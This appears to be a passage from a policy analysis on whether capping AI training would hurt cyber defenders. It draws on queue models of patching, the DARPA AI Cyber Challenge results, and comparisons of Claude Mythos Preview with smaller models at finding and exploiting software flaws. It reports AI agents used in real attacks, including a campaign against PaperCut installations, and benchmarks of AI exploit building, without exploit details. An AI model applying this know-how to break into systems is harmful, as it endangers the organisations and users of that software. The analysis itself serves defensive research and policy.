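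### Finding and fixing as separate limits

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, modelled this queue more carefully. New flaws appear at random. Defenders take time to discover each one, and it then waits its turn for a patch. Meanwhile, attackers start targeting the flaw, and those already exploiting it attract others. Each attacker leaves after using it.

In this model, the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if two conditions hold:

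- discovery rate > growth rate of attackers
- patching rate − arrival rate of new flaws > growth rate of attackers

The growth rate of attackers is the rate at which each one attracts others, minus the rate at which each one leaves. If either condition fails, a few flaws wait unusually long and attract so many attacks that the average becomes infinite. This happens because the model lets the number of attackers grow forever, so Cosandal and colleagues also analysed a version in which interest in a flaw fades. The model's result about the bottleneck is more useful than the infinite average.

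An equal boost to both sides can break these conditions. Suppose defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1.5, while each attacker attracts others at a rate of 2 and leaves at a rate of 1. Attackers then grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1, so defenders are ahead. If AI triples discovery and attraction but attackers leave at the same rate as before, discovery rises to 4.5 and attackers' growth rises to 6 − 1 = 5, so defenders fall behind. In Cosandal and colleagues' own numerical example, patching kept up but discovery did not. The staff with five patches a day have the reverse problem.

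A defender with a fixed budget does best by dividing it between finding and fixing bugs so that the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the arrival rate. A defender with a long backlog should therefore spend the next dollar on fixing. That defender would lose little if a cap kept better bug finders away, but one whose engineers are waiting for something to fix could lose a lot.

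A patch protects only those who install it. Cosandal and colleagues cite a reported 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to target recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents made their first real break-in within four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. A defender who takes two months to install patches has no useful lead over such an attacker.

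Averages are also misleading when some defenders are slow to patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies offence-defence theory to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. Suppose that nine-tenths of machines follow the 60-day schedule in the worked example and the rest take 360 days to install half of the remaining patches. On day 180, each fast machine has 125 open flaws and each slow one has about 707. The slow tenth accounts for nearly two-fifths of all open flaws. If those organisations also cannot afford the newest model, a longer lead helps them only through the patches that others write.

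### What analysts expect from AI

Analysts who look beyond bug finding have mostly declined to say whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers do and nine that defenders do. Some pairs of arguments seem contradictory, but both are right. Attackers need to succeed only once, but they must also get through every layer of defence between them and their target. They choose the target and the timing, while defenders design the systems and can monitor activity inside them.

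Lohn then asked how AI would change each argument and listed 44 expected effects on cyber conflict. For example, AI may help engineers design systems with fewer weaknesses, but it will probably also give them more products to defend, and more complex ones. Lohn concluded that the field has too many parts for a single answer and called the individual judgments preliminary. Whether a cap would hurt defenders therefore depends on the defender and the task.

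The Center for a New American Security was more worried about attackers in a 2025 report supported by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. The report found that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them watch more systems and respond in real time, but its author, Caleb Withers, gave three reasons why this could change.

Running the best models can cost defenders more than attackers. Suppose a thorough search costs $1,000 per program. A company with 2,000 programs would pay $2 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick five and pay $5,000. A freeze on training wouldn't create this problem and might ease it if engineers kept making existing models cheaper to run.

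Withers also feared that AI would eventually carry out whole attacks by itself. Sophisticated operations have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which helps explain why cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Autonomous systems could remove that limit. The Hugging Face break-in, ten months after the report, showed that AI agents could already do much of the work, so a freeze would now come too late to prevent such attacks altogether, though it could still prevent more capable ones.

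The remaining reason is that defenders need more reliable tools than attackers do. A hospital can't use a defensive tool that sometimes crashes its systems, though a criminal attacking the hospital could tolerate such crashes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt without an agreed way to check their quality, while attackers have no such difficulty. It describes the overall balance as uncertain and partly dependent on choices about access, research funding and deployment standards. Better models might solve the reliability problem, which is an argument against a freeze, but defenders could also make progress on testing and standards with the models they have.

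The National Academies, which advise the US government, take a firmer position in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) and expect the near term to favour attackers. Their reason, similar to the one Heaton relayed from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is that AI can easily speed up an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw or deceiving a victim, but helps less with defenders' checking, coordination and repairs.

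The National Academies say that limits on access to leading models, on hardware exports and on the distribution of models may give defenders some time, but doubt that such limits can last as capabilities spread globally. They hope that in the long run AI will let defenders continuously find flaws, patch them and watch for intruders, using knowledge of their own systems that outsiders can't easily get. Defenders could start building these defences with existing models under a freeze, but a rollback would take away the models they need.

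## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge as a controlled test

How much a freeze would hurt defenders depends on how well existing models find and fix flaws. The largest controlled test of this so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Competitors built cyber reasoning systems, which find vulnerabilities and write patches without human help. DARPA had held a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but its competitors' systems had no language models and worked on simplified programs for an artificial computer.

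The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in real open-source software, so they could count what each system missed. That isn't possible with ordinary software, because nobody has a full list of its flaws.

### The rules of the final

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The final began on 26 June 2025, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), and DARPA announced the results that August. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the contest, written with access to the organisers' data and the code of all seven systems. About half of the co-authors belonged to the winning team, but the others included organisers and members of two rival teams.

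The systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and its members could not step in if something broke. The organisers blocked internet access except to approved commercial models and a few setup resources.

The scored part consisted of 48 tasks from 24 projects, which ranged from a small library for reading photo metadata to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on old flaws, so that a language model could not rely on a memorised answer. In 32 tasks, a system received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find what the change had broken. In the other 16, it had twelve hours to search the whole project. Each task came with at least one harness, a small program that passes test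 input to part of the project. To prove a flaw, a team had to supply an input that made the project's code fail when run through a harness.

The organisers weighted each submission by how much work it would save a developer, so a proof earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Teams could earn up to 1 point for judging whether another tool's bug report was genuine. They could also earn up to 7 for correctly grouping their findings about one flaw, or lose 7 for a wrong grouping. Proofs and patches lost up to half their value if they arrived late.

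Wrong submissions also reduced a team's score, but only slightly. A team that was right half the time on a task lost about 6% of its points for that task. This penalty probably understates how much a volunteer maintainer would mind having to reject every second patch.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

The seven systems differed a lot in detail but followed similar steps. Suppose the task is the echo server described earlier, which accepts the user's stated message length without checking it.

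1. **Build.** The system compiles the program together with a memory checker that stops it at any stray read.
2. **Search.** Fuzzers send the harness large numbers of inputs. Meanwhile, a language model reads the code and lists suspicious places, such as the missing length check.
3. **Prove.** A model writes a short Python script that produces a message of four letters with a claimed length of 5,000. If the checker stops the program, the system has its proof. If not, the model tries again, and the fuzzers can use the failed input as a starting point.
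4. **Patch.** A model reads the crash report, looks through the surrounding code and proposes a change.
5. **Check.** The system rebuilds the program, runs the proof again and usually runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error message and makes another attempt.
6. **Submit.** The system compares the crash with earlier ones to avoid reporting the same flaw twice, then sends in the proof and the patch.

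Most of this is scaffold in the sense used earlier, since the model only makes suggestions and ordinary software tests them. A model that is often wrong can still be useful in the proving step, because a suspected bug that isn't real won't produce a crash. Errors are harder to catch in the patching step, because a bad patch can pass every test.

### Three designs

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with a system that used nearly every technique available. The team reasoned that each method fails on different programs, so it ran several bug finders side by side, with shared inputs, and used eight patching agents with different methods to fix the flaws found. Kim and colleagues report that one module, which used language models to generate inputs for both C and Java, produced about 71% of the proofs that passed verification.

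The New York security company Trail of Bits came second with a cheaper system. Its engineers divided the work into small, fixed steps and used a language model only where conventional tools weren't good enough. The patching component had separate agents to find the cause, choose a strategy, write the patch and learn from failures. The engineers avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed a mid-tier model could handle each step if it was simple enough.

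Theori, an American and South Korean security company, gave the models much more freedom. It used language models for every part of the job and kept fuzzing as a backup (Theori, 2025). Theori thought it was the only team to ask models to write crashing inputs directly, but Zhang and colleagues found four others that did.

Theori's method of sorting bug reports shows how cheap screening by a model can make expensive investigation affordable. About 99.9% of the reports from its conventional code checker were false alarms. A model therefore scored each report for about a tenth of a cent, and an agent investigated only the most promising fifth, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, scoring would cost $10 and the investigations $1,000, compared with $5,000 to investigate them all. If ten of the reports were genuine and the filter kept every one, the cost would be about $100 per genuine flaw.

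The table shows how the three systems did. Its list of models comes from DARPA programme manager Andrew Carney's award slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Top three models | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini |
| Spending on cloud computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |
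| Spending on models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Spending per point | $263 | $181 | $151 |
| Correct patches, as a share of those submitted | 84% | 79% | 32% |

Trail of Bits (2025) advertised its cost of $181 per point as remarkably efficient, but Theori's points were cheaper. Theori's less restricted approach made it less accurate, and without the penalty for wrong submissions it would have come second. Kim and colleagues saw a clear link between spending and performance, but it can't have been very tight, because the fourth-placed team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, spent nearly twice as much as Trail of Bits.

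### Counting the results

Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average.

Reports of the success rate differ because DARPA first said that the final contained 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63. Teams found 54 of the flaws, so the correction raised the discovery rate from 77% to 86%. They patched 43, so the patch rate rose from 61% to 68%. The corrected announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63 planted flaws. As a share of the 54 identified, it would be 80%.

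All these rates combine the results of seven teams. The best single system, Team Atlanta's, found 43 flaws, so a defender running only one system should expect a result closer to that. Running all seven would mean paying for all of them.

DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides count any successful proof, patch, judgment on a report or grouping as a task, so this is not the cost of fixing a flaw. At $152 each, the teams' total spending of $359,000 would cover about 2,400 successful tasks, so a single flaw must often have counted many times. Theori spent the least per patched flaw, making about 20 correct patches for $31,800, or roughly $1,600 each. That is still cheap for security work, though it excludes the cost of the engineers who built the system and the experts who judged the patches afterwards.

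The systems had done much worse in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA (2024) reported that they found 22 planted flaws, patched 15, and found one real bug in the database engine SQLite.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

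Better models surely contributed to the improvement, but the teams also had another year to work on their systems, and the flaws and projects were different. The organisers also changed the rules. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before it could score for a patch, which held back systems that were better at fixing flaws than at finding them.

### Language models or fuzzing?

Defenders could still use fuzzing under any training cap. To test fuzzing alone, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on the same tasks three times. Together, the three runs found 34 of the 63 flaws.

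The teams' systems found 22 flaws that these fuzzers had missed. If DARPA's total of 54 is right, plain fuzzing could find the other 32, so about three-fifths of the discoveries did not require a language model. Many of the 22 needed input that fuzzers rarely produce, such as a valid PDF or spreadsheet with a particular internal structure, or text that matched a certain pattern.

Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit for those 22, but this is an inference, because nobody reran a system without its models. Their best evidence is the fourth-placed team, which added only language models to ordinary fuzzing and found several flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Longer fuzzing might also have found some of those flaws.

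The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, showed that a team can find many bugs without heavy use of models. It relied on fuzzing and conventional analysis, used models in supporting roles, and spent $1,100 on models. By the original count it found 41 flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta, which spent $29,400. It finished sixth mainly because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its points for patches.

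All seven systems used language models to write patches and had no substitute for them. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler patching agents, which produced 57 and 53 patches that passed every automatic check. Human experts then rejected 26 of the first agent's patches and 20 of the second's. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. Others stopped an endless loop after an arbitrary number of rounds without fixing its cause.

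The better teams improved on this by testing each patch against several crashing inputs, or by fuzzing the patched program again. Even so, about a sixth of Team Atlanta's patches were wrong. A defender still needs people to review patches, and can fix only as many flaws as they have time to review, as in the queue models above.

Scores in the final depended less on models than on whether the systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but almost stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark's compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse, which finished last, ran out of memory on its main scheduler and produced little besides more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Team Atlanta's lead is therefore weak evidence that it had chosen better models. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was combining the techniques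 into a reliable system, a problem engineers can work on under a freeze.

### What planted flaws cannot show

The contest's organisers could score a planted flaw only if an input to a harness made the program fail in a way that a machine could detect. A flaw that let one patient read another's records without causing an error would not have counted, though it could matter a great deal to a hospital.

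Many of the flaws were also easier to find than those in old, well-tested code. Five repeated one mistake within a single large function, and a few were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag". Thirty were in recent changes of 163 to 1,407 lines, including 15 of the 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. The systems therefore showed most of their advantage when they knew roughly where to look. That advantage is useful for checking new code before release, but it is weaker evidence of how well the systems would work on code that has been in use for ten years.

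The contest can't show whether software flaws are sparse or dense, because the organisers chose how many to plant. It also didn't include attackers, who could have used the same systems and skipped patching, which is the harder part. Competitors didn't have to persuade maintainers to accept their patches or hospitals to install them.

The systems did find some real flaws. DARPA counted 18, for which the teams produced 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Most of the Java flaws made the program run out of memory or stack space. Such flaws usually let an attacker crash a program, which is less serious than taking control of it.

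### After the contest

The finalists' later work is better evidence. DARPA offered them another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, up to $10,000 per project. By the time the offer ended in March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and DARPA had awarded $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Carney told the outlet that the teams had kept finding and patching flaws since then. Team Atlanta had found some in U-Boot, which starts up many small devices, and 42-b3yond-6ug had found flaws in Linux that could let attackers disable equipment widely used in infrastructure.

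Nobody had arranged for these flaws to be findable, so the systems clearly work outside the contest, though they needed changes first. The teams had to produce reports that people could read, and Trail of Bits built a new system for medical devices, whose software usually comes without source code. Justin Cappos, who helped design the contest's format, said the tools had performed better than expected but that many AI-generated bug reports were still "junk" (NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*).

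Operators of power, water and health systems have been slow to accept the help offered. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations. Others did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, thought their own staff were enough, or wanted it but could not get permission. Theori sells the system as Xint, so it had a commercial reason to seek more agreements. The most successful partnership so far is between Trail of Bits and the US health department, which have together fixed many flaws in medical devices.

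No cap kept these operators from using AI. DARPA required every finalist to publish its system as open-source software, so the code is free, but running it costs money. Zhang and colleagues noted that the systems were built for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while a small team of developers needs something that runs cheaply on one machine. A simpler version of these systems would probably help many defenders more than a stronger model would.

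### What a cap would have removed

The finalists depended mostly on commercial general models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2024 and the first half of 2025. A freeze now would leave those models in use, along with the stronger ones that followed. A rollback to 2023 models would remove all the main ones. Defenders would keep their fuzzers, which found about half of the planted flaws, but would lose the part of each system that wrote the patches. The effect of a rollback to the end of 2024 is less clear, because it would remove Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini but leave GPT-4o.

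An access restriction could have stopped the systems too, because the models they relied on ran on the model developers' computers. Only Team Atlanta used an open-weight model of its own, a version of Meta's Llama it had trained to pick out relevant code for patches. The contest gave teams little reason to try such models, so its results are weak evidence of how well defenders would do with them.

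A limit on total computing power would have had a more uneven effect. Of the $359,000 the teams spent, only $82,000 went on language models. Most of the rest paid for ordinary processors that compiled and fuzzed programs, and a limit on AI chips would not affect those. Such a limit could still make each request to a model slower or more expensive.

The best argument against a freeze here is that Theori relied so heavily on language models because its system would improve "for free" as the models got better. Under a freeze, its engineers would have to find those improvements themselves. It is hard to say how much this would weaken such systems, because nobody has rerun the systems from the final on the models available at the semifinal. The experience of the winner, Team Atlanta, suggests that the loss might be small for simple fixes. The team was surprised to find that smaller models such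 as GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had released before the semifinal, often did better at its patching tasks than larger ones.

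## How capable a model does bug finding need?

The AI Cyber Challenge suggested that defenders can do a lot without the newest model. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 seemed to be evidence against this. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it held back a general release. It first gave access to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Other researchers then tried to find the flaws Mythos Preview had found using weaker models, and their results are the most direct evidence on whether defenders need the most capable models.

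### What Anthropic claimed

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Their simple scaffold put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies then started on the highest-rated files, with a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability. Each copy could read the code and run the program to test its guesses, and a final copy judged whether a reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash the machine.

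Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessors. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another, models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a five-point severity scale. At the two mildest grades, Opus 4.6 and a related model each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes, and Mythos Preview produced 595. At the most severe grade, which means taking full control of the program, the older models had none and Mythos Preview had ten.

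By Anthropic's figures, the model was a little over twice as good at causing crashes and far better at building exploits, but Anthropic sells the model and ran the tests itself. Outsiders could check few of the model's new discoveries at the time because more than 99% of them were still unpatched.

### The same flaws, with smaller models

Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, sells an AI system that finds and patches flaws, so it competes with Anthropic's security work and benefits if customers think the scaffold matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws described in Anthropic's announcement and showed it to eight small or cheap models.

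One flaw was in FreeBSD, another operating system. The code copied part of a network message into a fixed space without checking that it would fit, a mistake much like the one in the echo server described earlier. All eight models found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. To find it, a model had to notice a missing check and then work out that very large numbers could make two contradictory comparisons both true. Fort graded the answers and, two days after publication, also tested whether models could tell that the patched FreeBSD code was safe.

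| Model | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Runs that correctly called the patched FreeBSD code safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 |

Fort called this pattern "jagged" because a model that does well on one task may fail the next, and its size is a poor guide to which tasks it will fail. GPT-OSS-120b got the only A+ here but failed a simple exercise in following data through a few lines of Java, which the smaller GPT-OSS-20b passed.

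A training cap would have to be very strict to rule out the model that got the A+. It uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, so by the earlier rule of thumb, training it on even 100 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. A cap might still affect its successors, since developers often use large models to help train small ones.

### A needle and a single straw

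One objection to Fort's test is that he gave the models the function containing the flaw, whereas a real search starts with thousands of files and no hint that any of them has one. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also suggested thinking about how large numbers wrap round. One commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous scan, but replied that a good scaffold narrows the search in the same way.

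Six of the models examined both the original code and the patched version, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched version. A model that calls nearly all code vulnerable is of little use even if it finds every real flaw, because its answers don't help separate flawed code from safe code.

The problem gets worse when real flaws are rare. Suppose a tool checks 35,000 files, about as many as Fort later scanned in the FreeBSD kernel, and catches all 35 that contain a serious flaw. The work left for reviewers then depends on how often the tool wrongly flags a clean file.

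| Clean files wrongly flagged | False alarms | Reports to read per real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 23,310 | 667 |
| 1 in 20 | 1,748 | 51 |
| 1 in 100 | 350 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35 | 2 |

If each report takes an hour to review, the tool in the top row would keep one full-time reviewer busy for more than eleven years. The tool that wrongly flags 1 file in 100 would take about ten weeks. With a tool that missed half of the flaws but wrongly flagged only 1 clean file in 1,000, reviewers would read three reports for each real flaw they found. Many short-staffed teams would prefer that tool to one that catches every flaw but raises ten times as many false alarms.

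The top row makes small models look worse than they are, because the patched function was nearly identical to a flawed one and the prompt asked for flaws. The models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, but even a much lower rate causes trouble at this scale.

### Whole files and whole projects

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a real search. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and asked them simply to find the vulnerability. Three were leading commercial models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the others were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw, for 80 runs in total. In only three runs did a model name the right function as its main finding, and it never explained the flaw completely. In another 18, it mentioned the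 function but gave something else as the main finding.

The models did much better when given the function alone. All three commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and Opus 4.6 worked out at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw every time. Gemini missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. Semgrep's summary, that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", is harsher than these results justify, at least for FreeBSD. Semgrep also concluded that models work best when conventional software first picks out promising code, but it sells such software and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

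Fort answered the objection in *System Over Model* with a scanner that uses cheap models on whole projects. One model writes a short security briefing on each file. A second request uses the briefing to look for common kinds of memory error, and further rounds try to reject whatever it finds. Fort tested the scanner with six models on the whole FreeBSD file, three times each. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the patched file once. The scanner missed the flaw more often than models did in the earlier test on isolated code, but it raised far fewer false alarms about it.

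Semgrep's models and Fort's were tested on the same FreeBSD file, though some of Fort's were much weaker. The scaffold probably explains most of the difference in results. Fort's prompts included worked examples of memory errors, while Semgrep's plain prompt gave no guidance and its scoring penalised a model that listed the right flaw second. Fort also built the scanner after Anthropic had published the flaw, so its success on that file is weaker evidence than new discoveries would be.

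Fort ran the scanner with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, on the FreeBSD kernel's 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks, and AISLE reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. The weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time.

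Another researcher, clearbluejar, found the reviewing harder. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. With Gemma 4 31B, it produced 157 candidates, of which 30 passed the checks. Only one of the 30 was a real defect, and it was not the flaw from Anthropic's announcement. Gemma found that flaw in all 17 repeat runs on the same file, so the miss was bad luck. The false alarms were a more lasting problem, so clearbluejar, who teaches a course on such tools, added a stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each flaw. This cut the list from 30 to 5, which a reviewer would still have to check by hand. When given the known FreeBSD flaw, the new stage kept it every time.

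### Independent measurements

Outside tests confirm that Mythos Preview was better at attacking computer systems than earlier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to weakly defended systems.

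The gap was wider on tests of exploit building alone. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two benchmarks led by university researchers. The first gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of them, and no other model tested with the same scaffold did so with any. On the second, which has 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran its own models on both benchmarks, although the first benchmark's creators checked its results.

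Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit building, and only one explicitly tests defence, by having models write rules for detecting attackers.

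Epoch AI found it much harder to say whether Mythos Preview was better at discovering flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise could reflect more searching rather than a better model, because Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models. If twice the searching finds twice the flaws, defenders could have matched the May figure by spending 3.6 times as much on the old models. Epoch AI thought the practical advantage in discovery lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. Saxe similarly told Reuters that Mythos was an incremental advance at finding bugs.

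Anthropic released Mythos 5 two days before the review came out. Epoch AI judged the model only modestly stronger at hacking. On one test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview and 17% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### curl, scanned again and again

Both sides of the argument cite curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on more than twenty billion devices. Its developers had used AI scanners for months before Mythos Preview appeared and made 200 to 300 fixes as a result. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, then received a report from someone with access to the new model. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The curl team accepted one, of low severity; three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded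 that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", though he also wrote that all modern AI models are good at finding flaws and that projects should use them.

Later discoveries in curl weaken Epoch AI's inference that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. By 26 May, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026), and Stenberg reported eighteen in his weekly email of 12 June. AISLE's system found six of that summer's flaws (SecurityWeek, 2026), and AISLE says they included the oldest security issue ever reported in curl. That flaw must have been in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it.

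The same thing happened in August. Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's security tool could find nothing more in curl. AISLE then sent 29 reports, and within days the curl team had accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). This is good evidence that code can still have vulnerabilities after a scan finds none, and that a better scaffold can outperform a well-known model. It isn't evidence that a small model would have been enough, because AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, and didn't say which ones found these flaws.

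Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for checking important open-source projects. The flaw could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely. In November, the service reported 45 more suspected vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg did not know which model the service used.

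By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. One of the world's most carefully checked programs still had that many, so different models and scaffolds must be finding different flaws. Defenders can therefore find more flaws by scanning again with a different tool of similar strength, but attackers can do the same.

### How much a stronger model helps at each stage

Finding and fixing a flaw involves several tasks, and a stronger model helps much more with some than with others.

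Search, or deciding where to look, is the easiest part of bug finding to replace with money and engineering. Anthropic asked a strong model to choose the most promising files, while Fort paid to run a weak one on every file. Scanning every file with a weak model works less well for flaws that depend on how distant parts of a program interact. Fort wrote that the simple scanner would probably miss most of the flaws AISLE had found in OpenSSL, along with many complicated logic errors. A stronger model should help find those.

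In detection, the model has the right code in view and has to see what is wrong with it. Extra capability adds almost nothing for a simple flaw like FreeBSD's. It can help with a subtle one, but repeated attempts may help as much. If runs are independent, a model that spots a flaw in one run out of three has about a 98% chance of finding it at least once in ten runs (1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). But a model with a blind spot for a flaw, as Gemini has for the OpenBSD one, will keep missing it, so Semgrep recommends using several different models. Each additional run also brings more false alarms.

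A stronger model seems to help defenders most with triage, which means deciding which findings are real and how serious they are. Professional reviewers hired by Anthropic looked at 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. The curl team's experience was worse, but the two results are more compatible than they seem. Most of the 45 reports in November described real bugs that the service rated as low-severity vulnerabilities and the team rated as not vulnerabilities. If "none" counts as a level, the two ratings were one level apart, but that level decides whether maintainers have to publish a security warning. Stenberg's team has also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A better scaffold can also do some of the triage, as clearbluejar's extra stage did.

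There is little evidence on how much a stronger model improves patching. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the same advances made Mythos Preview better at both exploiting and fixing flaws, but they gave no figures for fixes. Some of the patches that came with November's curl reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the problems were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. Earlier that year, curl's developers were so overloaded that they stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July. A model that wrote patches they could accept with little checking would help them a great deal.

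The newest models are furthest ahead in building exploits. Mythos Preview built about ninety times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.6 and succeeded on about ten times as many flaws in the larger university benchmark. Fort asked small models to reason about exploits, and some of their plans looked plausible, but he never had them build one.

### Whether the gain goes mainly to attackers

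Defenders can usually patch a flaw without building the working exploit an attacker would need to use it. If frontier models' clearest advantage is in building exploits, then stopping at a weaker model might hinder attackers more than defenders.

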